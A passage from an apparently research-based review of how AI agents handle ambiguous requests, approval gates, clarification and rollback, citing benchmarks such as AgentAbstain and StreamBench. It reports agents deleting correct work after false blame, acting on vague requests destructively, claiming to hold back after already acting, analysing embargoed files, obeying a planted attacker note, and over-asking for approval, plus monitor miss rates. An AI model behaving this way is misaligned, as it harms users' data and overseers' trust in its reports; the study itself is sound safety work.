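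Deng and colleagues also tested outdated approvals, using banking tasks in the Agno framework. A user approved a transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account, and another payment then used up the reserve. The transfer still went ahead in all four runs with each of the three models. In a second set, the user withdrew one transfer and approved another, but the first transfer ran before the system processed the new message, again four times with each model.

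The second failure matters most for an ambiguous request. A user may approve a step, realise from the next message that the agent has misunderstood, and correct it, but the old approval still takes effect. Guarded commits would not automatically prevent the first failure either, because the adapter checks the plan, the policy and the content but does not stop other conditions from changing. The agent would have to check the account balance again immediately before acting.

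### What a series of approvals adds up to

Even a gate that works perfectly can fail if each prompt covers only one call. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A note planted by an attacker leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The request is wrong only because the file's contents were copied from the full invoice rows several steps earlier.

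Hossain and colleagues argue that the interface should therefore show the combined effect of the pending call and the earlier steps. They built one that displays the user's original restriction, the exact call, and a sentence stating the consequence, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The user can open the events on which that sentence is based. A separate monitor records which files came from which others, so the display does not depend on the agent's description of its own work.

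They compared four interfaces with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per interface. Every participant decided whether to approve each of 12 actions by an agent that handled email, shared documents or purchasing. Six of the actions broke the user's restriction. The table gives the results, with workload measured by NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on which a higher score means more effort.

| Interface | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Correct decisions | Median time | Workload |
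|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 68.3% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 73.3% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 77.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Restriction and combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 80.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The last two interfaces contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of organising those facts around the consequence. After adjustment for the type of task and other factors, the consequence view reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the true effect could be zero. The evidence for giving people more information is stronger. Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% with the short description to 32.5% with the full log, although the full log more than doubled the time per decision.

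The consequence view did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such actions with each interface. A single sentence may compress a long chain too much.

Staged execution is especially prone to this problem because the agent chooses early steps that each look harmless on their own. In the file clean-up, it might copy some invoices to a temporary folder to work out their type, then share the folder with a colleague who can identify the owner. A user could reasonably approve either step alone, but under reading C, the two together disclose records that the company should no longer hold.

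Software can catch some of these combinations without a person. When Hossain and colleagues used their monitor to block suspicious actions automatically, two small models carried out unsafe effects in 6 and 7 of 120 attacked runs, compared with 52 and 58 without it. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. But the monitor needs a written restriction to compare with the action, and an ambiguous request may not contain one.

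### Holding back a correction until there is evidence

An agent may also destroy good work in response to a user's mistaken complaint. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, built 365 tasks in which an agent has correct, finished work and then receives a false claim that this work caused a problem. The agent cannot access the facts that would show whether the work is faulty, so the right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

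In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a mismatch. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged that no replacement existed and that removing the certificate would leave the site without secure connections, then removed it. Across 14 models run in Claude Code, the agent damaged correct work in between 12.5% of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) and 60.1% of runs (MiniMax-M2.7).

The researchers then tried three remedies with two of the models, GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, in four different agent programs. The first was a written instruction to present new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work. The second was a gate that withheld destructive calls until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the request a second time. The third used the same gate but activated it only when the recent conversation showed signs that the agent had accepted the blame or ignored evidence.

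| Remedy | Agent accepted the blame | Agent damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Written instruction | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| Gate with warning signs | 18.5% | 10.8% |

The gate on irreversible actions cut the damage by about 72%. Agents accepted blame for imaginary mistakes more often with the gate than with the written instruction, but the gate still worked because they could apologise without acting on those mistakes. The instruction alone cut the damage by about 69%, so in this test the gate did only slightly better than a well-phrased rule.

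Every accusation in the benchmark was false, so a remedy could not lose points for delaying a justified repair. Such a delay would matter when a request has conflicting readings. "You shouldn't have archived those" could be a mistaken complaint or the first sign that the user wanted the files erased. Nothing on the server would confirm the second reading, so the gate would block the deletion until the user repeated the request. That delay is probably reasonable when the deletion is irreversible.

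### Approval fatigue

All these gates depend on the person reading the prompt. Anthropic's figures for its coding agent suggest that people often don't. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. About a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

A high approval rate could also mean that nearly all the requests are harmless. In a sample of internal use from March 2026, OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent Codex approved 99.1% of the actions that needed extra permission. Boredom can't explain an automated reviewer's approvals, so most such requests are probably routine. A similar reviewer at Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, blocks about 4% of the actions it examines.

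An experiment by Anthropic separates the two explanations better. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. But even early on, roughly five in six testers approved the command, so fatigue explains only part of the failure.

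The testers worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic published the result when it was making an automatic reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. That reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had earlier found that its reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

The file clean-up shows how much attention a gate needs. Deleting the files at once had an expected loss of 500, all of it from the 0.5 probability that the user meant the archive. Suppose the agent proposes the deletion, a user who meant the archive rejects it with probability *r*, and a rejection prevents any loss. If the cost of the delay is negligible, the expected loss is

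```
0.5 × 1,000 × (1 − r) = 500 × (1 − r)
```

If *r* is the testers' 13.6%, the gate's expected loss is 432. Archiving the files immediately had an expected loss of 43, so the gate does better only if *r* is above 91%. People would probably look harder at a prompt about their own files, but an agent should not propose a risky step merely because the user can refuse it.

Other studies suggest that the content of prompts matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Eighty reports involved users who had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action.

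People may still judge approval prompts poorly when they see fewer of them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions shown in prompts. The highest rate came from the group whose own written rules determined which actions needed a prompt, although those rules also changed the mix of actions they saw. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that approval rose and scrutiny fell among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents.

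*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to shift their attention from approving each action to stepping in when needed. That habit suits work that the user can repair afterwards, but it offers little protection against a deletion that takes less than a second.

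Automatic reviewers avoid fatigue, but they struggle to decide what an ambiguous request permits. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a piece of software). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The reviewer is designed to block this because the request is vague and the deletion is irreversible. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

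### An argument for showing the readings

The rest of this section is an argument, not a research finding. When a request has conflicting readings, an approval gate should show what the agent would do next under each one, because the agent cannot tell from a yes or no which reading the user intended.

If the agent asks "Delete 4,000 files from the project server?", a user who meant reading B or C would say yes. So might a user who meant A and assumes the agent has already copied the files to the archive. The agent would treat each yes as consent to permanent deletion.

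A refusal is also hard to interpret, because the user may want the files archived, may have noticed one still in use, or may just want to wait until the end of the month. Agents commonly look for another route after a refusal, and *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that this can feel like overreach when the user objected to the purpose of the action rather than the particular permission. For example, an agent that may not delete the files might move them to a temporary folder that empties itself after a week.

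A gate for the same decision could offer these choices instead:

| What you want | What the agent will do next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the files, but not on the server | Copy 4,000 files to the archive, then delete the originals | You can still open them in the archive |
| Get rid of the files | Delete 4,000 files without making a copy | Nobody can recover them |
| Something else | Wait for your instructions | Nothing changes yet |

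Readings B and C share a row because the agent's remaining steps are the same for both. A user who meant A can see that the second choice would destroy the files, even if they had not realised their request was ambiguous. The last row gives some protection when the agent's list omits the intended reading.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes prompts in some existing tools that let the user edit an action before approving it or comment on a plan, rather than only answer yes or no. Both options help a user who has noticed a misunderstanding, but the prompt still shows only one reading of the request, so the user has to notice the misunderstanding without help.

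Some indirect evidence suggests that people respond to a broader view. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan may prompt more careful thought because it shows where the work is heading. But it also arrives when changes are easy to make, and people may reject one just to refine it, so the difference does not measure attention alone.

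The system could store the chosen reading of the request in the approval record, along with the content and path that guarded commits already check. If the user later corrected the reading, the approval would lapse. In the banking tests by Deng and colleagues, the old transfer went ahead because the user's new message did not cancel the earlier confirmation.

The main drawback is that such a prompt takes longer to read. Participants in the study by Hossain and colleagues needed about twice as long with the consequence view as with a short description. An agent should therefore show the readings only when they differ on the next irreversible step, and carry out the steps they share without a prompt. A list of choices can also steer people towards the nearest option when none fits. To find out whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks, researchers could give each participant a private intention,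 show half of them a yes-or-no prompt and the other half the list of readings, and count how often the agent does what the participant wanted.

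## AgentAbstain: whether agents notice several readings and ask in time

An approval gate can show the user several readings only if the agent has found more than one. Suppose a language model turns "clear the old files off the project server" into the single goal of deleting them. Deletion is then the only candidate goal, so every step towards it passes the test for agreed steps, which are those that help under every candidate goal. Replanning doesn't help, since each new plan serves the same goal. Staged execution therefore depends on how often agents notice a conflict before they act.

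### Tasks in matched pairs

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested whether 17 models, the newest from spring 2026, hold back when they should. An agent *abstains* in this benchmark if it refuses or asks for clarification in its final message and has not taken the action in question. An agent that completes the safe parts of a task and holds back the rest also counts as abstaining, so a staged agent would not be penalised for doing the safe parts first.

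The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so the agent should act in one and not in the other. In one pair, the clear version tells the agent to save a revised email as a draft without sending it. The other version tells it to "finalize" the draft, which could mean saving or sending it.

That pair belongs to the ambiguity category, which has 30 pairs and covers requests whose interpretations lead to different actions or answers. AgentAbstain illustrates the category with "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving messages, deleting them or unsubscribing from mailing lists. This category is the closest to the file clean-up of all the tests covered so far.

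An agent passes a pair only if it acts on the clear version and abstains on the flawed one, so an agent that always acts or always abstains scores zero. An agent that acts with probability *p* regardless of the task passes a pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

For tasks that change something, a program checks which tools the agent called, and a language model judges its final message. For tasks that only ask for information, only the language model's judgement is used. Language models also wrote the tasks and environments. Three of the researchers rated between 94% and 98% of a sample of 100 pairs as well designed, but agreed slightly less often on categories with subjective boundaries, such as ambiguity.

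### How often agents held back

No model passed 60% of the pairs, and the average was 46%. The next table shows the average result across all 17 models for each category.

| Reason to abstain | Pairs passed |
|---|---|
| The agent lacks a tool it needs | 67% |
| A necessary tool keeps failing | 56% |
| Tool results reveal an unexpected danger | 55% |
| The request omits a necessary detail | 51% |
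| The request is ambiguous | 39% |
| The action is high-stakes and the user gives no sign of having considered the consequences | 36% |
| The request contradicts itself | 33% |
| Sources of information disagree | 28% |

Agents did best when something they needed was missing or broken. An ambiguous request gives no such signal, because the agent can find a plan that works for whichever reading it chooses.

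The results for individual models show two different ways of failing.

| Model | Acted on clear version | Abstained on flawed version | Passed both | Passed both, ambiguity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.4% | 65.2% | 59.4% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.3% | 61.2% | 52.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 68.0% | 48.7% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5 | 82.2% | 62.1% | 48.0% | 53.3% |
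| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.7% | 44.8% | 33.3% | 19.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 tied overall, but Gemini acted too readily while Opus often held back on clear requests. The last column can't rank the models reliably because one pair is worth more than three percentage points and each model attempted each task only once. When the researchers ran GPT-5.5 three times, its result changed on 16% of the flawed versions. Even GLM-5, which had the best ambiguity score of all 17 models, passed barely half the pairs. On average, when a model handled the clear version correctly, it abstained on the ambiguous one 48% of the time.

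The agents were also no more careful when an action would change something. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of such tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. A staged agent needs to be more cautious before steps it can't undo.

Some safe outcomes were also due to luck. Liu and colleagues examined five failures in the ambiguity category, involving verbs such as "finalize", "reconcile" and "clear", and found that no model had pointed out the ambiguity. Opus 4.7 saved the email draft instead of sending it, but didn't mention the other meaning. In another case it cleared a usage history without settling what "clear" meant, then asked about two other items only because it couldn't find them.

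### Acting first and declining afterwards

In 115 runs (2.6% of the runs on flawed versions), the agent took the action or delivered the answer and then said it had held back. Liu and colleagues call this *post-hoc abstention*. It was most common in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, at about 10% and 9% of their runs on flawed tasks that change something.

In one task, seven models cancelled a flight and only then objected that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The contradiction was in the request, so they could have found it before calling any tool. A staged agent would have searched for a replacement flight first, since searching changes nothing, and required a check before cancelling.

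Other failures were more frequent. In 19.7% of runs on flawed versions, the agent went ahead without objecting. In another 17.8%, it took no critical action but never explained why, so the user had nothing to respond to.

Agents often continued after noticing a problem. In the three categories where the problem appears only in tool results, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received the result that revealed it. GPT-5.4, for example, remarked that a file was confidential and embargoed, then analysed it anyway. An agent could likewise mention a second reading and still carry out the first.

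Agents also act on vague requests in practice, as one did with the old branches in Anthropic's incident log. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses as an example a similar type of failure listed by Microsoft's AI Red Team, in which an agent told to "get rid of" one record deletes the whole database table.

### Instructions to hold back, and checks outside the model

The easiest remedy is an instruction in the system prompt. Liu and colleagues tried a strong version that told agents to check, before acting, that the request was unambiguous, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask if it wasn't. The share of pairs passed rose from 40.1% to 62.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 36.9% to 58.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It fell from 59.1% to 51.2% for Opus 4.7, which was already cautious and now acted on only 56.4% of the clear requests. Liu and colleagues knew all eight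 categories when they wrote the instruction, so a deployer's own wording might work less well.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that training and evaluation reward agents for proceeding, so a program outside the model should enforce the pause. Before each tool call runs, their program checks that the required fields are present, that the system is in the expected state, and that the user has authorised the action. It uses a separate language model for the authorisation check.

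The study tested seven models on 120 hazardous scenarios, where the agent lacked information, confirmation or authority, and on 24 safe ones. The scenarios involved personnel records and computer infrastructure.

| Set-up | Hazardous scenarios in which the agent stopped | Safe scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 51–80% | 25–92% |
| Written instruction only | 63–83% | 4–83% |
| Check outside the model | 87.5–91% | 75–92% |

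The ranges run from the worst model to the best. With the written instruction, GPT-4o's completion rate on the safe scenarios fell from 79.2% to 4.2% because it kept asking for approval that the user had already given. The outside check avoided this, but there were only 24 safe scenarios, so each one changes the rate by about four percentage points.

The check for missing information would not catch the conflict in the file clean-up. It looks for fields that the tool requires, and a delete command with a folder and a cut-off date has all of them. Only the authorisation check could stop the deletion, so the guard's model, instead of the agent, would have to decide whether "clear" amounts to permission to delete.

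### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

AgentAbstain's evaluation ends when the agent asks a question, so it doesn't show whether the question was useful. It also doesn't distinguish an agent that is unsure what the user wants from one that is unsure how to do it.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report these two kinds of doubt as separate numbers. The first is the agent's confidence that its next action will make progress. The second is its uncertainty about the request, from 0 if the request has exactly one correct interpretation to 1 if critical details are missing. The agent must ask if this uncertainty is 0.5 or higher. A single confidence score would mix the two kinds of doubt. In the file clean-up, an agent could be certain that the delete command would work and still be very unsure whether the user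 wanted deletion.

Matsnev tested five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, with 100 tasks for each combination of model, method and setting. Half of the requests had details removed, such as the colour of a shirt or where to put a mug. If the agent asked about a missing detail, the simulator revealed the full request.

The measure was F1, which combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of incomplete requests that led to a question. On the household tasks, separating the two kinds of doubt gave an average F1 of 0.68, 73% higher than using a single confidence score. On the shopping tasks, the average was about 0.46.

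The design implies that an agent that asked about every request would score an F1 of 0.67, because it would miss nothing and half its questions would be needed. The new method barely beat that score on the household tasks and fell below it on the shopping tasks, although asking every time would bother every user who had been clear. GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the incomplete shopping requests. GLM-4.7 asked about 83% of them, and 69% of its questions were needed.

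The extra reporting may also have distracted the agents from the task. Across the study's five benchmarks, average task success fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with separate scores. Matsnev found failed runs in which the agent wrote at length about whether the request was complete and then gave its action little thought.

### Choosing a question by what it reveals

Once an agent has decided to ask, it can compare questions by their *expected information gain*, the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the goal:

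```
gain(Q) = H(goal | context) − E[ H(goal | context, Q, answer) ]
```

H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for branching times, and E averages over the possible answers. In the file clean-up, the probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an entropy of 1.49 bits. Asking "does anyone still need these files?" separates archiving from the two forms of deletion and reduces the entropy by 1 bit on average. Asking "does the law require us to erase them?" reduces it by 0.72 bits on average.

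Real conversations have too many possible goals and answers for this calculation. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, therefore trained a small model to ask good questions, using a reward based on the true goal:

```
reward = (1/L) × [ log P(true goal | context, Q, answer)
                   − log P(true goal | context) ]
```

L is the length of the written goal in *tokens*, the pieces of text that a language model processes. The reward is positive if the answer makes the true goal more probable to the model, and zero if the model chooses not to ask. During training, a simulated user revealed information only when asked specific, relevant questions, so the model couldn't earn a reward by asking vague ones.

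The researchers trained a questioner on shop tasks and tested it on 115 other shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. With one agent, average success across the two domains was 15.4% without questions, 14.9% with an untrained questioner and 17.8% with the trained one. Training also reduced the questioner's interventions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. A questioner trained on another model's ratings of question quality did equally well on shop tasks but cut airline success from 14.3% to 8.0%. Across five different agents, the information-gain method raised success by 3.7% and added 0.3 steps on average.

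The questioner runs after a tool call, when the result suggests that information is missing. That works for a failed search but is too late for a deletion, so a staged agent would have to run the questioner before each irreversible call.

Information gain also doesn't measure what is at stake. Once the user has said that nobody needs the files, asking whether the reason is cost or law would gain 0.97 bits, even though the agent should delete them either way. The question about the law gains only 0.72 bits at the start, but it cuts the expected loss of acting from 43 to 3, before counting any loss from delay, because it prevents the unlawful copy. An agent should therefore weigh each question by the losses its answer could prevent.

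### Clarifying before a task or after a failure

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) compared resolving ambiguity before a task with resolving it during the task. Agents operated a desktop computer in OSWorld, a benchmark in which a script checks the outcome. The researchers gave one group instructions rewritten to state what the script would accept. For a second group, a simulated user explained after a failed attempt what had gone wrong, and the agent could retry up to five times. A third group could also retry but learned only that the attempt had failed.

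The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed in all three of its runs.

| Model | Original instruction | Clarified in advance | Retry, told only of failure | Retry with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

Explanations after a failure helped most, but the comparison favours them because the agent got extra attempts and the simulated user could see the evaluation signals. The simulated user could therefore explain failures that a real person might not understand. For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with a clarified instruction did slightly better than repeated attempts without an explanation, but for Kimi it did worse.

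An agent can use this kind of feedback while it prepares a list or edits a draft. It can't retry a permanent deletion, so only clarifying in advance can help with that step. Even with clarified instructions, GPT-5 failed at least once on 42% of the tasks.

### When the intended reading is not on the list

Even an agent that looks for several readings may miss the right one. Suppose the user wants the files archived, but the model lists only the two readings from the file example that call for deletion, one to save money and the other to comply with the law. Both readings support permanent deletion, so it counts as an agreed step even though the user doesn't want it.

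The agent's own risk estimate also omits the archive reading. It divides all the probability between the two listed readings and calculates an expected loss of zero for deletion. If *m* is the probability that the user meant the archive, the true expected loss is 1,000*m*. Waiting four hours for an answer loses 20, so deletion is the worse choice if *m* exceeds 2%.

Generating more candidates helps if their mistakes are independent. If ten independent candidates each had a 30% chance of missing the intended reading, all ten would miss it about six times in a million. But when one model writes all ten, they may all miss it for the same reason, such as the model not knowing that the company has an archive. The chance that all of them miss it then stays at 30%, however many the model writes, and their agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is.

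Using different models might reduce this problem, but they miss some of the same flaws. On 16 of the 263 pairs in AgentAbstain, nearly every model completed the clear version and at most one abstained on the flawed version. In one health task, location records placed a user at two points about 7 kilometres apart within ten minutes, too far to travel on foot. None of the examined models questioned the records.

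Reversible steps protect the user even when the intended reading isn't on the list. Suppose the user wanted the files moved to a new project server, which nobody had considered. Listing and marking the files leaves that goal as easy to reach as before. If the agent also renames a folder and can change the name back, this adds at most the time needed to rename it and undo the change, which is the bound given earlier for a reversible step.

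The labels can still have the same gap, however, because nobody adds a marker such as `was-copied` for a reading that nobody has thought of. The safest early steps are therefore those that only read data and don't disclose what they find, because they assume the least about what the user cares about.

Reversible steps also only postpone the mistake unless something reveals the missing reading before the first irreversible step. Agreement among the candidates can therefore justify a reversible step, but it shouldn't be enough to allow permanent deletion, even if every precondition has been checked. A person should see the marked list first, because someone who finds 4,000 invoices due for deletion can object for a reason that no model had generated.

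## StreamBench: what a late change of goal costs

Sometimes the user's intention becomes clear only after the agent has acted, and the agent then has to repair what it has done. Zhai and colleagues, whose April 2026 paper supplied the definitions of reversible and compensable steps used so far, study a closely related problem in their benchmark, StreamBench, where a user changes clear instructions while an agent is working. The cause is a change of mind rather than an ambiguous request, but the repair is much the same.

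### Four classes and a ratio

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes and derive what each costs if it conflicts with the new instructions.

| Class | Example | Cost of a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (I) | Search for venues | None |
| Reversible (R) | Draft a budget | The cost of the exact inverse, usually small |
| Compensable (K) | Send a proposal | A cost that no algorithm can avoid |
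| Irreversible (X) | Make the final payment | The agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions |

Zhai and colleagues call actions that only read "idempotent". The name is misleading because it normally describes any action that has the same effect whether the agent performs it once or twice. That includes some actions that change the world, such as setting a flag.

The StreamBench paper concludes that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". Even a better planner can't unsend an email, for instance. The claim is reasonable, but it follows directly from the definitions, so an experiment can illustrate it without adding much support.

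They also define a *reversibility ratio* for each task:

```
ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all tools available for the task
```

A task with 12 tools, 9 of them idempotent or reversible, has a ratio ρ of 0.75. A designer can calculate this before the agent starts, but the ratio counts available tools, not the actions the agent takes. Zhai and colleagues state that a run of *n* actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions with unavoidable costs. That would be true if the agent used every tool equally often. In one of their runs, the ratio was 0.25 and the agent had taken nine actions when the instructions changed. The formula gives an average of at least 6.75 such actions, but the agent had taken one.

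For the same reason, the ratio can't show the benefit of staging. An agent that leaves its payments until last has the same ratio as one that starts with them.

### Compensation in databases

The idea of compensation comes from databases. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes completely or not at all, and a long one can hold up shorter ones by occupying the data they need. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a *saga*, so that other work can run between them. If the saga can't finish, the system runs compensating transactions to amend the completed parts.

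By then, other people may have acted on the completed parts. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, use the example of a customer who returns goods. The sale may already have led the shop to order more stock and add the customer to a mailing list. The shop's policy determines whether the customer gets a refund or store credit, and whether the shop cancels the stock order. The result must be consistent but need not match what would have happened without the sale.

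arc42's *saga pattern*, a reference page for software architects, describes two features of the modern version that matter here. Compensation runs in reverse order, so the system undoes the latest step first. A saga can also have a *pivot*, a step after which it must continue to the end. In a staged plan, the agent should learn which reading the user intended before it reaches the pivot.

Several systems apply sagas to language-model agents. *SagaLLM* (2025) pairs every operation with a compensating one. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) logs tool calls and looks up pairs such as booking and cancelling a flight. When retries and alternative tools can't fix a failure, RAC compensates dependent steps before the steps they depend on.

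If the system finds no compensating tool, it assumes that the original tool had no side effects. Reversibility Classes does the opposite and treats unknown calls as irreversible. The system's assumption could lead it to treat a non-refundable payment as harmless, and Perera and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may need further work.

### The Revision Absorber

Zhai and colleagues' repair method, the *Revision Absorber*, starts when new instructions arrive:

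1. It goes through the agent's past actions from the beginning, skipping those that are idempotent or reversible. For each compensable or irreversible action, it asks a language model whether the action is compatible with the revised instructions. It stops at the first conflict.
2. It sets the return point just before that action.
3. It undoes every reversible action after that point and compensates every compensable one. For an irreversible action, it calls a fallback routine.
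4. It removes the discarded steps from the agent's context, and the agent plans again from the current state of the world.

In one run, an agent organising an indoor dinner took eight idempotent or reversible steps, such as searching for venues or drafting a budget, and then sent out a proposal. The user asked for an outdoor barbecue instead. The Absorber skipped the first eight steps, found that the proposal conflicted with the new request, compensated for it and replanned. The result scored 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 5, with one wasted action.

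An agent that restarted from the beginning discarded all nine steps, reached its step limit and scored 1.67. An agent that continued without correcting the proposal scored 1, as did one that ignored the change.

Zhai and colleagues prove that this return point minimises the combined cost of compensation and discarded work. They assume that neither cost falls as the agent goes further back, and that only compensable and irreversible actions can conflict with the new instructions. The agent must go back at least as far as the first conflict, and going further can't reduce the total.

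The return point also need not be unique, contrary to the proof. The assumptions allow costs to stay the same, so if the step before the conflict was a zero-cost lookup, going back past it would be equally good. The theorem leaves out the cost of the new plan and the quality of the result.

The assumption about which actions can conflict is riskier. Suppose the agent in the file clean-up has copied the old files to the archive and labelled this step reversible, because it can delete the copy. The user then says the law requires the company to erase the records. The Absorber skips the copying step when it looks for conflicts, so the unlawful copy remains unless the agent notices it while replanning.

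The published algorithm also undoes steps in the order the agent took them, whereas sagas use the reverse order. If the agent created a folder and then put a file in it, the Absorber would try to delete the folder first.

### The main experiment

StreamBench has three scenarios of 12 to 15 steps, all using simulated tools: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. Zhai and colleagues varied the reversibility ratio and tested five kinds of goal change, such as adding, tightening or replacing a requirement. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3, and a separate DeepSeek model scored each result three times after inspecting the emails, bookings and payments.

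The 1,008 runs cover seven strategies with 144 runs each. The table shows the five main ones.

| Strategy | Quality (1–5) | Wasted actions | Actions undone or compensated | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told everything at the start | 3.79 | 0 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Full restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 | 116,600 |
| Continue without rollback | 2.78 | 0 | 0 | 137,000 |
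| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 0 | 110,000 |

The Absorber and the full restart produced results of similar quality. In a pooled analysis that included other models, the Absorber scored 0.11 lower than the restart, with a 95% interval from 0.27 lower to 0.05 higher. The Absorber discarded far less work but used 17% more tokens. Its clearer practical advantage is that it undid or compensated fewer actions, because each compensation might be another correction that somebody has to read.

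Knowing about the change from the start made the largest difference. The agent that knew everything in advance scored 0.72 higher than the Absorber and used just over half as many tokens.

### What the test design decided

Zhai and colleagues sent each change immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, and wrote it to contradict that action. The first conflicting step was therefore always the latest one, and the Absorber had only one action to discard. This timing largely explains its low waste.

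Further tests used a scripted stand-in for the language model and changed the goal at other times. When the change came about 90% of the way through, the Absorber wasted 1.28 actions and a restart wasted 6.67. When it came after every compensable and irreversible action was complete, the Absorber wasted 2.10 and a restart wasted 7.67. The Absorber's advantage fell from about fifteen times to about four.

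The measure of waste is also unclear. Zhai and colleagues define waste as actions that the agent took before the change and later discarded. In the barbecue run, the restarted agent had taken nine such actions, but the recorded waste was 17.

One of the two remaining strategies always returns to just before the first compensable action, whether or not that action conflicts. It scored 2.90, and Zhai and colleagues attribute the 0.17 gap between it and the Absorber to this strategy sometimes going back too far. But the changes were written to contradict that first action, so both strategies should have returned to the same place. The gap may therefore be mostly noise.

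That makes the Absorber's lead of 0.29 over continuing without rollback less impressive. The lead also varied with the reversibility ratio, as the quality scores in the next table show.

| Strategy | ρ = 1.00 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 0.50 | ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision Absorber | 3.70 | 3.06 | 2.84 | 2.92 |
| Full restart | 3.93 | 3.07 | 2.80 | 2.67 |
| Continue without rollback | 3.70 | 2.78 | 2.96 | 2.92 |

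The Absorber led only at a ratio of 0.75. A tie at 1.00 is expected, because the agent then has no compensable tools and the Absorber has nothing to roll back. At the two lower ratios, where repair should matter most, rollback brought no improvement. If each ratio had the same number of runs, the average lead would be 0.04, which doesn't match the overall lead of 0.29, so the breakdown may cover a different set of runs.

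The kind of change mattered too. When the user tightened a requirement, for example by setting a budget limit, the Absorber scored 2.72 and continuing without rollback scored 1.92. When the user only added something, the scores were 3.60 and 3.63.

On a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the Absorber had a smaller lead over continuing without rollback, scoring 2.07 against 1.88 with 60 runs per strategy. Ignoring the change did as well as the Absorber, at 2.08, and a full restart scored 2.48. Zhai and colleagues suggest that rollback helps only an agent that can replan well afterwards. The judge, itself a language model, may also not have separated poor results reliably.

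### Keeping more of the finished work

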